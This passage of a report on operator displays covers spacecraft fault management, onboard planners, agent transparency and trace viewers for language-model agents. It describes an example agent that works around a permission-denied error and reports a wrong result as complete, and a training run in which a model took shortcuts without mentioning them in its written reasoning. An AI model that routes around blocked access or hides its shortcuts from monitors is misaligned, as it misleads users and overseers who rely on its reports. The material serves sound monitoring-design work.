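L can be as high as 361 seconds (about six minutes) if one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, but only 76 seconds if one in five is wrong. A wrong diagnosis can also lead an operator to switch off working equipment, which average time doesn't measure. For actions that are hard to undo, a confirming step is worth the few seconds it takes, even when the software is usually right.

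### Showing the sources side by side

Elsie's main area could show the fault summary, the electrical diagrams or the full message log, but only one at a time. A strip beneath it always showed the five newest messages. New messages pushed out older ones, so the strip still contained the root-cause message in only two scenarios. In the others, pilots had to open the log, which hid the diagrams.

The eye tracker showed that pilots looked at the fault summary at least twice during diagnosis in 84% of trials, and more than twice in 68%, although its contents had not changed. They returned to the messages and the electrical diagrams about as often. With Elsie, when the fault summary was on the screen, more than half of the eye movements away from the message strip went straight to the summary. The pilots were evidently checking one source against another, much as MTV's users compared channels on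 aligned plots.

Hayashi and colleagues suggest that pilots went back because each look added only a little evidence, or because they forgot some of what they had read whenever they turned to the flight display. Either explanation is a reason to keep the summary, the messages and the checklist in view together. In Elsie, the log could have gone in the checklist area, which stayed mostly blank during diagnosis.

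This recommendation is based on how people searched. Neither interface let pilots see the log and the diagrams at once, so the experiment didn't measure how much time that would save. The benefit should be smaller when the software names the cause, because pilots with Besi hardly used the log.

Side-by-side views also don't reduce the amount of text to read. While diagnosing the fault and searching for the checklist, pilots spent about 31 seconds reading messages and menus with Elsie and 11 with Besi. They looked at the log for an average of 2.4 seconds at a time, compared with 0.9 seconds for the flight display. Hayashi and colleagues propose indenting the messages that usually describe effects under those that usually describe causes, so that a pilot can find the likely causes at a glance.

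### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and the habitat

Researchers at Texas A&M University built the assistant Daphne-AT to help astronauts with life-support faults when they are too far from Earth to get advice from there. It reads live telemetry, alerts the crew to values outside their normal range, suggests causes and offers procedures. Users can also type or speak questions in ordinary language. According to *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred entries that links components to their anomalies and those anomalies to procedures.

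Josan, Dutta and colleagues, in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, tested it with 12 people whose average age was about 25. The participants, all graduate students, worked in a virtual model of HERA, the sealed habitat in Houston where NASA simulates long missions. They tried to resolve five anomalies with the assistant and five without it:

| | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT | p |
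|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Workload score | 66 | 46 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness rating | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.052 |

The students also worked faster with the assistant. While the research was still under way, Selva and colleagues described all the results as significant improvements.

The researchers then tested the assistant in the real HERA habitat, where eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, lived for 45 days each. In the first mission, each person worked alone on six anomalies, and the crew then handled six harder ones together. They had the assistant for half of each set. Texas A&M Engineering reports that, across the eight crews, the assistant had no significant effect on how long they took to resolve anomalies.

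Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks differences in training and experience are part of the reason. The habitat crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise on different anomalies. Someone who already recognises a fault and knows the procedure gains little from being shown both. The assistant's knowledge also comes largely from the habitat's own procedures, so a well-trained crew may already know most of it. The two groups differed in training and professional background, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

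A lack of data seems a weaker explanation, at least for people working alone. If all the missions followed the plan of the first, 32 people handled 192 anomalies individually, compared with 120 in the laboratory, so an effect as consistent as the one among the students would probably have shown up. But the group exercises involved only eight crews, so a modest time saving could easily have gone undetected.

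Time is only one measure of the assistant's value. A trained crew might work just as fast without it but occasionally choose the wrong procedure. Astronauts on the way to Mars may also resemble the students in one respect, since they may face a fault they last practised a year earlier. A fair test for such a mission would leave a long gap between training and the fault.

In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, the same group (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the assistant should explain its diagnoses. Participants resolved simulated anomalies in two sessions. In one, the assistant gave only a diagnosis and a recommendation, and in the other it also explained the diagnosis. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness.

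Operators' performance matters most when they are looking for the cause of a fault, because an explanation can persuade people without making them more accurate, as in the experiments described in the previous section. The most useful explanation of a fault is one that an operator can check, such as "flow is low but the pump's current is normal". If a reading contradicts it, the operator has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

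### Joining diagnosis and effects

NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System combines the schematic view, the root cause, the effects and the procedure. *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work* describes the version that McCann, Spirkovska and Smith built for the electrical system of the Deep Space Habitat, a full-size mock-up of living quarters for a mission far from Earth.

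Its diagnosis relies on a model that records which faults each reading can reveal. Take a pump that receives electricity through a power controller, with sensors for the current to the pump, the pump's speed and the flow of fluid:

| Current | Pump speed | Flow | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Power controller failed |
| Normal | Low | Low | Pump failed |
| Normal | Low | Normal | Speed sensor failed |

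In each case the software looks for the simplest fault that explains all the readings. The result depends on how complete the model is. If all three sensors drew power from one source and that source failed, software whose model omitted the source might wrongly trace the fault to the power controller. The old Shuttle messages could lead to the same kind of mistake.

Sometimes the readings fit more than one fault. In McCann and colleagues' main example, either of two power converters, one of 24 volts and one of 28 volts, could have caused the alerts. The software then marks both converters with a question mark instead of choosing between them. It also marks the equipment further down the line in one of two ways:

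- **Certain effects** are parts that depend on both converters, so they have lost some function whichever one has failed.
- **Possible effects** are parts that depend on only one of them, so they may turn out to be unaffected.

The distinction lets a crew respond to the effects they are certain of before anyone has determined the cause. For instance, a crew that knows it has lost an oxygen sensor can take out a portable one immediately.

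The software suggests a test to find the cause. A crew member points a camera at an outside spotlight that only the 28-volt converter supplies, switches the light on and records whether it works. If it stays dark, the software identifies the 28-volt converter as the cause and removes the marks from equipment that depends only on the 24-volt converter. The test assumes that the spotlight works, because a burnt-out bulb would lead the software to identify the wrong converter. A careful crew would therefore choose a light that had worked recently or test a second device.

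Another mark identifies equipment that still works but has lost its backup. If the main connection to a converter fails and a spare takes over, nothing downstream stops, and a display that showed only failures would look normal again. The mark shows the crew that a second failure would now cut off the converter and everything it feeds. On the Shuttle, the flight rules required an immediate return to Earth if the main cooling loop failed, even though a second loop could do the work.

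Operators can also select a part on the diagram to see what would happen if it failed. The software marks the effects in the same way, but an orange bar and an orange label on each affected part distinguish this mode from live monitoring. A later addition links faults to the crew's timetable. In one demonstration, a failed converter made an inspection impossible, so the software scheduled the repair and moved the inspection to the end of the day.

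*A system for fault management for NASA's Deep Space Habitat* (Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues) reports three tests of the system in 2011 and 2012. In the first, three flight controllers rated it very favourably. In the last, four people used it during a ten-day stay in the habitat, where they had to restore some sensors within ten minutes of a simulated failure. The evidence, mainly ratings and comments, suggests that crews and controllers could use the system, but does not show that they found more causes, or found them sooner, than with other displays.

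One controller commented that, with the system guiding the crew, "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". This saves time when messages take 20 minutes to arrive. But if the crew and the controllers look at the same diagnosis, their agreement adds little evidence that it is right. Controllers would provide a better check if they formed their own view from the telemetry before seeing the diagnosis, at least when there is time.

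### Layout or automation

In the Shuttle trial, crews weren't given a root cause or linked checklists, so the gains came mainly from layout. Software did decide which box on a diagram to colour red, but the crews did the reasoning themselves, and they apparently did it faster when the relevant information was in one place.

Elsie and Besi both started from modern displays, and the difference between them came mainly from automation. Besi's electrical diagram was more graphical than Elsie's, but the times spent with each view suggest that this mattered little during diagnosis:

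| View in the main area | Elsie | Besi |
|---|---|---|
| Fault summary | 10.2 s | 11.8 s |
| Electrical diagrams | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| Message log | 15.8 s | – |

Pilots spent almost the same time on the summary and diagrams in both interfaces, about 21 seconds. About half of the 19 seconds saved came from spending less time reading the log. A better-arranged log might save some of that time without diagnostic software, so the 19 seconds may overstate what automation adds.

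When the budget for a dashboard is limited, these results suggest grouping related information and linking each message to its procedure before adding automated diagnosis. These two changes are relatively cheap, and neither depends on the software finding the right cause. Automated diagnosis requires a detailed model that engineers have to update whenever the machine changes. It is most valuable when operators must deal with several faults at once or have other urgent work, as the pilots did.

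These results come from simulators. NASA acknowledges in a review of the risks of poor computer interfaces that researchers have rarely studied such interfaces in operational spaceflight. The pilots who used Elsie and Besi also faced only faults that had a checklist. McCann and colleagues consider unforeseen failures the most dangerous kind, because even experts can't at first make sense of the symptoms and someone has to write a new procedure on the spot. There may then be no correct root cause for the software to name, and a diagram of what depends on what may be the most useful thing on the screen.

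## Showing what an agent decided and why

A conventional spacecraft carries out a list of commands at set times, so engineers can predict its readings closely, and a reading that departs from the prediction usually means something is wrong. An autonomous spacecraft receives goals and priorities instead, and its software chooses what to do and when. If it skips an observation, a part may have failed, or the software may have found a better use for the time. Operators therefore have to explain the decision as well as the readings.

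### Sound surprises and hidden faults

NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner to schedule its activities since October 2023. Operators send the rover activities with permitted time windows, priorities and ordering rules, and the planner arranges them into a schedule. It revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and also when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 Martian days and had run 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Each run can change what the rover does next, so a slightly warmer morning can change the afternoon's schedule.

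Some of these changes are welcome. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, mentions that the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching them. A dashboard that compared the rover's activity with its original timetable would have flagged the early filming as an anomaly.

The planner's normal behavior can also surprise operators. About nine times in ten, it starts an activity as early as the window allows, even if that wastes energy. An experienced operator might expect it to choose the time of day that needs the least heating. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) recommends training operators to expect early starts.

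A planner can also make a real fault harder to see. As Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, point out, it may reschedule tasks when a subsystem performs poorly and so hide the problem. Suppose a rover's battery loses part of its capacity:

| | Healthy battery | Weak battery |
|---|---|---|
| Activities requested | 20 | 20 |
| Activities started | 19 | 14 |
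| Activities completed | 19 | 14 |
| Success rate of started activities | 100% | 100% |

A panel that lists only completed and failed activities would show no failures in either case. To notice the weak battery, operators need to see which activities the planner left out and which resource ran short.

### Comparing one flight with thousands of simulations

From 2020 to 2023, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) studied how people could operate such spacecraft. The aims that JPL lists for the project include finding anomalies hidden by autonomous decisions. Its main test case was an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where the spacecraft would look for plumes rising from the surface. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe tools that would work as follows:

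1. Before a flyby, scientists enter their goals, and engineers describe what is uncertain, such as the number of plumes, the length of each activity and the chance of a camera fault.
2. The software picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, simulates the flyby with the spacecraft's planner, and repeats this thousands of times.
3. It groups similar outcomes into clusters, for example by which goals the spacecraft achieved.
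4. When telemetry arrives, operators select the cluster closest to what happened and lay the actual readings over the simulated ones.
5. A filter leaves only the unmatched event messages. These are messages that the cluster did not predict and predicted messages that never came.

An invented example shows why the clusters matter. Suppose the battery ends the flyby at 70–75% in simulations without a plume and at 55–60% in simulations where the spacecraft stops to photograph one. In the real flyby, the spacecraft finds no plume, and the battery ends at 57%. That is within the range of all the simulations, but at least 13 points below the cluster without a plume.

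The result depends on how the software chooses the closest cluster. If it matched the battery readings, it would select the simulations with a plume, and the battery would look normal. It is safer to match the spacecraft's actions first and then compare the readings.

If a flyby produces 400 messages and 394 match the cluster, the filter lets operators concentrate on the other six. It can also show that a predicted message, such as "heater off", is missing, which is hard to notice in a long list of messages that did arrive.

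*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses "in family" instead of "nominal" for behaviour that resembles the simulations. The terms aren't equivalent, because a flight with a camera fault can be in family if some simulations include that fault. A healthy spacecraft can also be out of family if it meets a situation that nobody simulated. Each cluster of simulations therefore needs a label showing whether they include a fault.

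### Estimating what the spacecraft did not measure

A distant spacecraft can't send all the information its planner had at each decision. The JPL researchers proposed filling the gaps with estimates from a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities to the available measurements and to models of how those quantities behave. The software compares several explanations to find the one that fits best. For example, if one magnetometer reading jumps and the next returns to normal, the software can test whether ignoring the first reading as faulty gives a better fit.

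The method can also help when an instrument finds nothing. A plume detector that reports no plumes may be right, or its threshold may be too high. Suppose that plumes are visible on 30% of passes, a working detector finds 90% of them, and there is a 5% chance that someone set the threshold so high that it finds none. A working detector then reports nothing on 73% of passes, if false detections are negligible. After one empty pass, the probability of a bad threshold rises only to 7%. After ten, it is

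0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73¹⁰) = 55%

But if plumes are visible on only 10% of passes, the same ten empty passes give a probability of 12%. Nobody knows in advance how common plumes are, so the display should show the assumption beside the result. It also needs to distinguish estimated values from measured ones, just as a plot should mark filled gaps. In 2021, adding these estimates to the operators' display was still future work.

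### The study with six participants

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues tested their designs with six people over three days. Two belonged to the project team and already knew the scenario, and the other four worked on JPL flight projects. The tools were click-through prototypes, which a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

Participants first planned observations of Triton, including one of a newly discovered plume that might disappear before the spacecraft arrived. They then reviewed simulated outcomes and finally examined the telemetry. The researchers had added a camera reset during the flyby. The spacecraft found and photographed the new plume but could photograph only the lower-priority one of the older targets, a result that looked wrong but had an explanation.

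Participants generally completed their tasks. They started with the summary of all outcomes, then opened individual clusters to see where a plan came close to running out of time or power. One engineer thought switching between clusters could also suggest what the planner had done before the full data arrived.

Users relied mainly on the timeline and less on the task graph, which shows how tasks depend on one another. The autonomy engineer, a member of the project team, used the timeline and its warnings for almost all of the analysis and checked it against the resource plots. The scenario was simple, and the researchers expect that more complex plans will also need the graph. A timeline shows that an observation came late, but a chain of five dependencies may be easier to follow on a graph.

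The probabilities affected the scientists' discussions. One scientist objected when a new observation cut the chance of an existing one from almost 100% to 70%, although the existing one would still probably happen. Another complained that the detailed simulations came too late. The group had already argued on the assumption that making all three desired observations was impossible, but the simulations showed a 2% chance of doing so.

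The study helped find problems in the design, but it can't show that the tools help people explain an agent's behaviour. It didn't compare them with existing tools, and nobody scored the explanations as right or wrong. The facilitator's help also removed the difficulty of finding the right screen. The 2023 paper by Castano and colleagues reports a multi-day exercise in which operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions", but this confidence is weak evidence because people can be confident in a wrong explanation.

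### Measuring how well a flight matches

With thousands of simulations, operators can't judge every match by eye. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, 2024) proposes two similarity scores, each close to 1 for a good match and 0 for a poor one. One compares when each task passed through six stages, from waiting to completion. The other compares resources and states such as battery charge.

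Both use dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that allows for differences in speed. Take a battery reading at five moments:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

Compared moment by moment, the readings differ by a total of 30 points. Dynamic time warping can match both actual readings of 90% with the single simulated one, and both simulated readings of 60% with the single actual one, which reduces the total difference to zero. This matching keeps a late start from looking like an anomaly, but it can also hide a delay caused by a fault, such as a motor that has become slow to respond.

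The software finds the simulations with the highest scores of each kind, keeps those that appear in both groups, and averages each one's two scores. The highest average measures how closely the flight matched any simulation. The settings of the simulation with that average may also suggest what conditions the spacecraft met.

Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the scores on a one-hour scenario with ten tasks and five resources or states. They made 150 simulations by adding errors and noise to a single run, then compared them with two test runs:

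| Test run | Mean task score | Mean resource and state score |
|---|---|---|
| In family | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Out of family | 0.001 | 0.13 |

The separation is very clear, but the test was easy. The second run's tasks and readings were both very different from those in the simulations, and all 150 simulations were variations on one outcome. A real mission would also produce borderline cases, and two test runs can't establish where to set the threshold or how many false alarms it would cause. The test also didn't involve any operators.

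The task score also does not measure whether an activity achieved its purpose. In the paper's example, a vibrating spacecraft takes three blurry images. The camera completes every command, so the software records the task as a success, although the images are useless. The record had a separate field for the scientific result, but the score did not yet use it. A dashboard should show both the task result and the scientific result, so that operators can see when a completed task has produced useless images.

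### What Perseverance's operators see

Perseverance's team already uses simpler tools. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard that shows how the rover's schedule changed during the day, down to single activities. Other software updates the times in the original plan to match the latest telemetry. Engineers use this "as-run" plan to see what the rover did, work out the expected load on its battery and start the next simulation from the right state.

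The as-run plan removes one source of false alarms. If the rover drove an hour early, its battery charge should also have dropped an hour early. A power engineer using the original plan would find that drop unexplained, but the as-run plan accounts for it. Rossi and colleagues found that many subsystem health checks need little change once operators have reconstructed what the spacecraft did.

Explaining the planner's reasons takes more information. Operators can often tell from the schedule why an activity is at a strange time, but a missing activity leaves nothing to inspect. For schedules made on the ground, Perseverance's team has a tool called Crosscheck that goes through the scheduler's steps and shows why it could not place an activity.

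JPL's Downlink Inspector, a tool for examining onboard decisions, displays the task's priority, the order in which the planner considered tasks, and the times that each constraint allowed. Suppose that a rover took a photograph at 15:10 and the operator wants to know why it was so late:

| Constraint | Times allowed |
|---|---|
| Permitted window | 12:00–16:00 |
| After the drive | From 14:20 |
| Enough battery charge | From 15:10 |

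The photograph started at the first moment that met all three constraints, so the battery caused the last 50 minutes of delay. The display can also highlight the tasks that used the charge. This answers the power engineer's question, but a scientist may want to know why another observation had higher priority. Rossi and colleagues note that "why" means different things to people in different roles.

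Judging by Perseverance's records, operators seem able to manage with these tools. Waldram counted 25 incident and anomaly reports related to the new planning system, out of 159 for the rover since October 2023. Six concerned failed activities. He attributed the equivalent of 1.5 failures to the planner's software, 3.5 to problems with heating data and procedures, and one to a process on the ground. In some other cases, the rover merely scheduled an activity at an unexpected time. None of the reports led the team to abandon the planner.

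These counts include only problems that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many went unnoticed because of the planner. The team also had help that a dashboard doesn't provide. More than 150 staff took a training course, and for about six months a specialist in the planner joined the daily work and produced the as-run plan. The JPL researchers recommend a similar role, the autonomy engineer, for future missions.

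### Experiments on agent transparency

Researchers use the term agent transparency for showing operators an agent's plan, its reasons and the outcome it expects. Experiments on transparency have mostly tested advice that a person can accept or reject, which is easier to score than an explanation of past behaviour.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Every participant used three displays. The first showed basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Participants performed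 better with each addition, and their response time and workload did not increase.

Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uninhabited vehicles, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Showing how the aid had calculated its advice made participants' decisions faster and more accurate, and lowered their rated workload.

More detail can also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked participants to guide a convoy with advice from an agent that was right 66% of the time. Some saw no reasons for the advice, some saw reasons, and others saw reasons with additional detail. Reasons improved performance and made participants less likely to accept wrong advice, but with the additional detail, performance fell and participants accepted more wrong advice.

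Participants also trusted the agent more with greater transparency in the first two experiments. That is useful only if they can still recognise its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right:

| | Without reasons | With persuasive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 69 |
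| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 28 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes in this example, but the operator accepts eight more wrong recommendations. If a wrong recommendation could damage a vehicle, showing the reasons has made the display worse. Researchers therefore need to report results for the two kinds of decision separately.

What people could check may explain the difference between the experiments, though the experiments did not test this directly. A reason such as "vehicle B has more fuel" helps if the fuel level is on the screen. A longer explanation that the operator has no time to verify may only make the advice look well founded.

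### Traces of software agents

Software agents based on language models raise the same problem of explaining decisions. A language model chooses each step, and the surrounding program runs the tools it asks for, such as a web browser or a command line. The trace records these steps. Suppose a user asks an agent for this year's average monthly sales:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Open this year's sales file | Permission denied |
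| 09:00:04 | Search for other sales files | Last year's file |
| 09:00:09 | Start a helper agent | Helper running |
| 09:00:10 | Helper averages last year's sales | 4,200 |
| 09:00:52 | Write the report | "Average monthly sales: 4,200" |

Every step after the first succeeded, but the answer is wrong. Like the rover with the weak battery, the agent worked around a fault and produced a result that looked normal. A dashboard that showed only the final status would mark the task as complete.

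Trace viewers arrange the steps in several ways:

- **Tree:** Each step appears under the one that started it, so the calculation sits under the helper and the helper under the main agent. This shows who delegated what.
- **Timeline:** Each step is a bar whose length shows how long it took. The calculation fills most of the timeline, while the search that led to the wrong file is a short bar near the start.
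- **Graph:** Arrows connect the steps or states. If the agent tried the same file ten times, a graph could show one loop instead of ten separate lines.

None of these layouts would mark the mistake in the example. The mistake would be easier to find if the viewer linked the figure in the report to the file it came from.

*MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) separates three graphs that trace viewers can easily mix up. The component graph shows which agents and tools can interact. The workflow graph shows the permitted order of steps and the conditions for moving between them. The search graph records what happened in a particular run, including any branches the agent abandoned. An operator can compare the workflow graph with the search graph to see which of the possible paths the agent took, much as JPL's operators would compare a flight with its simulations.

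Zhang's measurements of a web-browsing agent also show how the choice of view affects what stands out. Scrolling and clicking made up similar shares of the agent's actions (29% and 31%), but scrolling took only 11% of the time spent on actions, while clicking took 44%. The two therefore look about equally important in a list, but clicking stands out on a timeline. Neither view shows which action caused an error. The experiments measured the agents' success and costs and did not test whether people understood the graphs.

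### Finding information and finding errors

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a trace viewer, *AgentGUI*, with people. It presents a run as a feed of activities, a timeline, a log of commands and a detailed record of model calls. The feed uses different visual styles for reasoning, tool requests and tool responses so that readers can skim it.

Eight participants answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing viewer, Hermes Dashboard. In one task the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. The researchers balanced the order of the viewers and used different traces, so participants couldn't reuse remembered answers:

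| | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per question | 145 s | 90 s | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% | 0.031 |

Participants answered faster without losing accuracy. They saved 59 seconds on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about the files it had produced. The first result was more consistent (p = 0.008, compared with 0.023). The researchers caution that a score of 50% with the older viewer contributed to the difference in accuracy.

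This is evidence that the layout helps people look things up. Some questions were about debugging, but participants were told in the quiz where to find the relevant information. Someone diagnosing a real failure has to decide what to look for. In the sales example, a participant might quickly answer "Which file did the helper open?" but not have thought of the question on their own. A test of diagnosis would give participants only the wrong result and score whether they found the step that caused it.

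The TRAIL benchmark, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), tests whether language models can locate the errors in a trace and identify their types. It has 148 traces labelled by people. When it appeared in May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score doesn't reflect what the strongest ones can do now, but it does show that models of the time could not reliably find and classify errors even with a complete trace.

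AgentGUI includes an automated "manager" that may be more useful to an operator than another view of the trace. It divides the task into checkable criteria and judges each one using evidence from the trace and the agent's files. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work with a report of the problem.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task that required 15 files. They ran small models of four sizes 50 times each, and one audit raised completion at every size:

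| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The largest gain appears to have come from fixing a simple file-saving error. The 4-billion-parameter model often tried to save files to a type of file path that its protected workspace rejected, so some files were never saved. The agent corrected the problem only after the audit identified it.

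The scorer checked that the files existed, but not that their contents were right. The agents also got a second attempt, and no comparison group got one without an audit, so some of the improvement might have come from asking the agents to check their work. Still, relying on the files, as the manager did, is a good principle for a dashboard, because a missing file can be confirmed without the agent's account.

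Once an operator suspects a step, the best check is often to change it and run the agent again. AGDebugger, a tool that Zhao and colleagues mention, lets developers edit earlier messages and restart a team of agents from there. In the sales example, the operator could restore access to this year's file and restart from the first step. A language model's output can vary between runs, so one corrected run is weak evidence that the operator has found the cause. Several runs with and without the change would be more convincing.

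### Written reasoning as a telemetry channel

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a viewer can show this text beside each step. Reading it can save an operator a lot of work. If the agent in the example wrote "I can't open this year's file, so I'll use last year's", the mistake would be obvious.

An agent's written reasoning comes from the same model that chooses its actions, whereas a voltmeter measures a rover's battery independently of the software that plans the rover's day. Training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

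"Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A dashboard that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, although the fall did not mean that the model was taking fewer of them. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

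Engineers can test this channel as they would test any detector. They need tasks in which a shortcut is possible and leaves evidence elsewhere, such as a record of opened files. Suppose that an agent takes a shortcut in 50 of 200 test runs and never mentions one that it didn't take:

| | First version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
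| Runs with no mention | 160 | 180 |
| Shortcuts among those runs | 10 (6%) | 30 (17%) |

The agent takes the same number of shortcuts in both versions, but an operator who relies on the absence of a warning is now wrong almost three times as often. The test therefore has to be repeated with every model update, and the dashboard should show its result alongside the model version tested.

A mention of a shortcut is still worth an alert, because the operator then has a specific claim to check. If the agent mentions no shortcut, that is weaker evidence that it took none. The viewer should label the text as the agent's own account and place it next to the commands, file changes and tool results from the same moment. In the sales example, an alert could then depend on which file the agent opened, regardless of the reasoning it gave.

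## Supervising many agents at once

An operator who spends ten minutes working through one agent's trace can't do the same for 20 agents running at once. The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how often each needs help, how long the help takes, and how quickly the operator can see on the display which agent needs it.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The estimate is

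N = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, one operator can supervise N = 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots. The operator gives each robot one minute in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured the number directly. They gave each participant 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, to search a maze, and counted how many were moving on average:

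| How the robot deals with obstacles | Dense maze | Sparser maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and continues | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round those nearby | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the robot, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another. It also depends on the display. When participants had to scroll to see the whole dense maze, the number of planning robots they kept moving fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

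A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Slow robots take longer to run into trouble, so one person can manage more of them. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, but the robots together covered about 80% more ground per minute.

### Waiting and false alerts

The estimate of ten robots leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that no two robots need help at once. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queueing theory predicts that a robot needing help will wait about two minutes on average. With seven robots, the average wait is about one minute.

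Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time includes time spent in the queue and any delay before the operator notices that a robot needs help. If the wait averages half a minute, the example gives 9/1.5 + 1 = 7 robots. The formula adds waiting time to intervention time, although the operator may be helping another robot during the wait. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

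In a simulation of unmanned aircraft, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the estimated number one operator could supervise by up to 67%. The main cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed help only in exceptional cases, the estimate fell by 36%.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so that limit allows seven robots. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator was busier. Adding an agent can therefore slow the response to all the others.

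False alerts reduce the number further. They take up the operator's time while the agent carries on working, so they add to the attention each agent needs without lengthening its cycle:

N = (NT + IT) / (IT + A)

Here A is the time spent on false alerts from one agent per cycle. Suppose that every real problem triggers one alert and that dismissing a false one takes 20 seconds:

| Share of alerts that are real (PPV) | False alerts per real one | A | Agents per operator |
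|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 s | 7.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 min | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 min | 2.5 |

Faster checks recover much of the lost capacity. When a quarter of alerts are real (a PPV of 25%), cutting each check from 20 seconds to 5 would raise the number of agents one person can supervise from 5 to 8.

In an experiment on robot teams, Chien, Lewis and colleagues compared automation that was 90% reliable with automation that was 50% reliable (*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, 2012). Operators resolved robot failures more successfully with the more reliable version.

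All these formulas assume that agents need help independently. If ten agents depend on one server and it fails, they may all raise alerts together, a small version of the alarm floods described earlier. If the operator spends one minute on each alert, the last agent would wait nine minutes. A single alert that names the server and lists the affected agents would let the operator deal with the shared cause first.

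### Warnings and attention in the Aalborg experiment

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues at Aalborg University tested how warnings affect people who supervise several robots (*Show Me What's Wrong*, 2024). They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed data from 21, excluding one who chose not to intervene. Each participant supervised three or six simulated robots, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes per condition.

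The robots followed planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one began to stray. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either returned to its path by itself or stopped. In the conditions with warnings, an orange icon marked the straying robot in a list beside the map. Without warnings, participants had to notice the deviation on the map.

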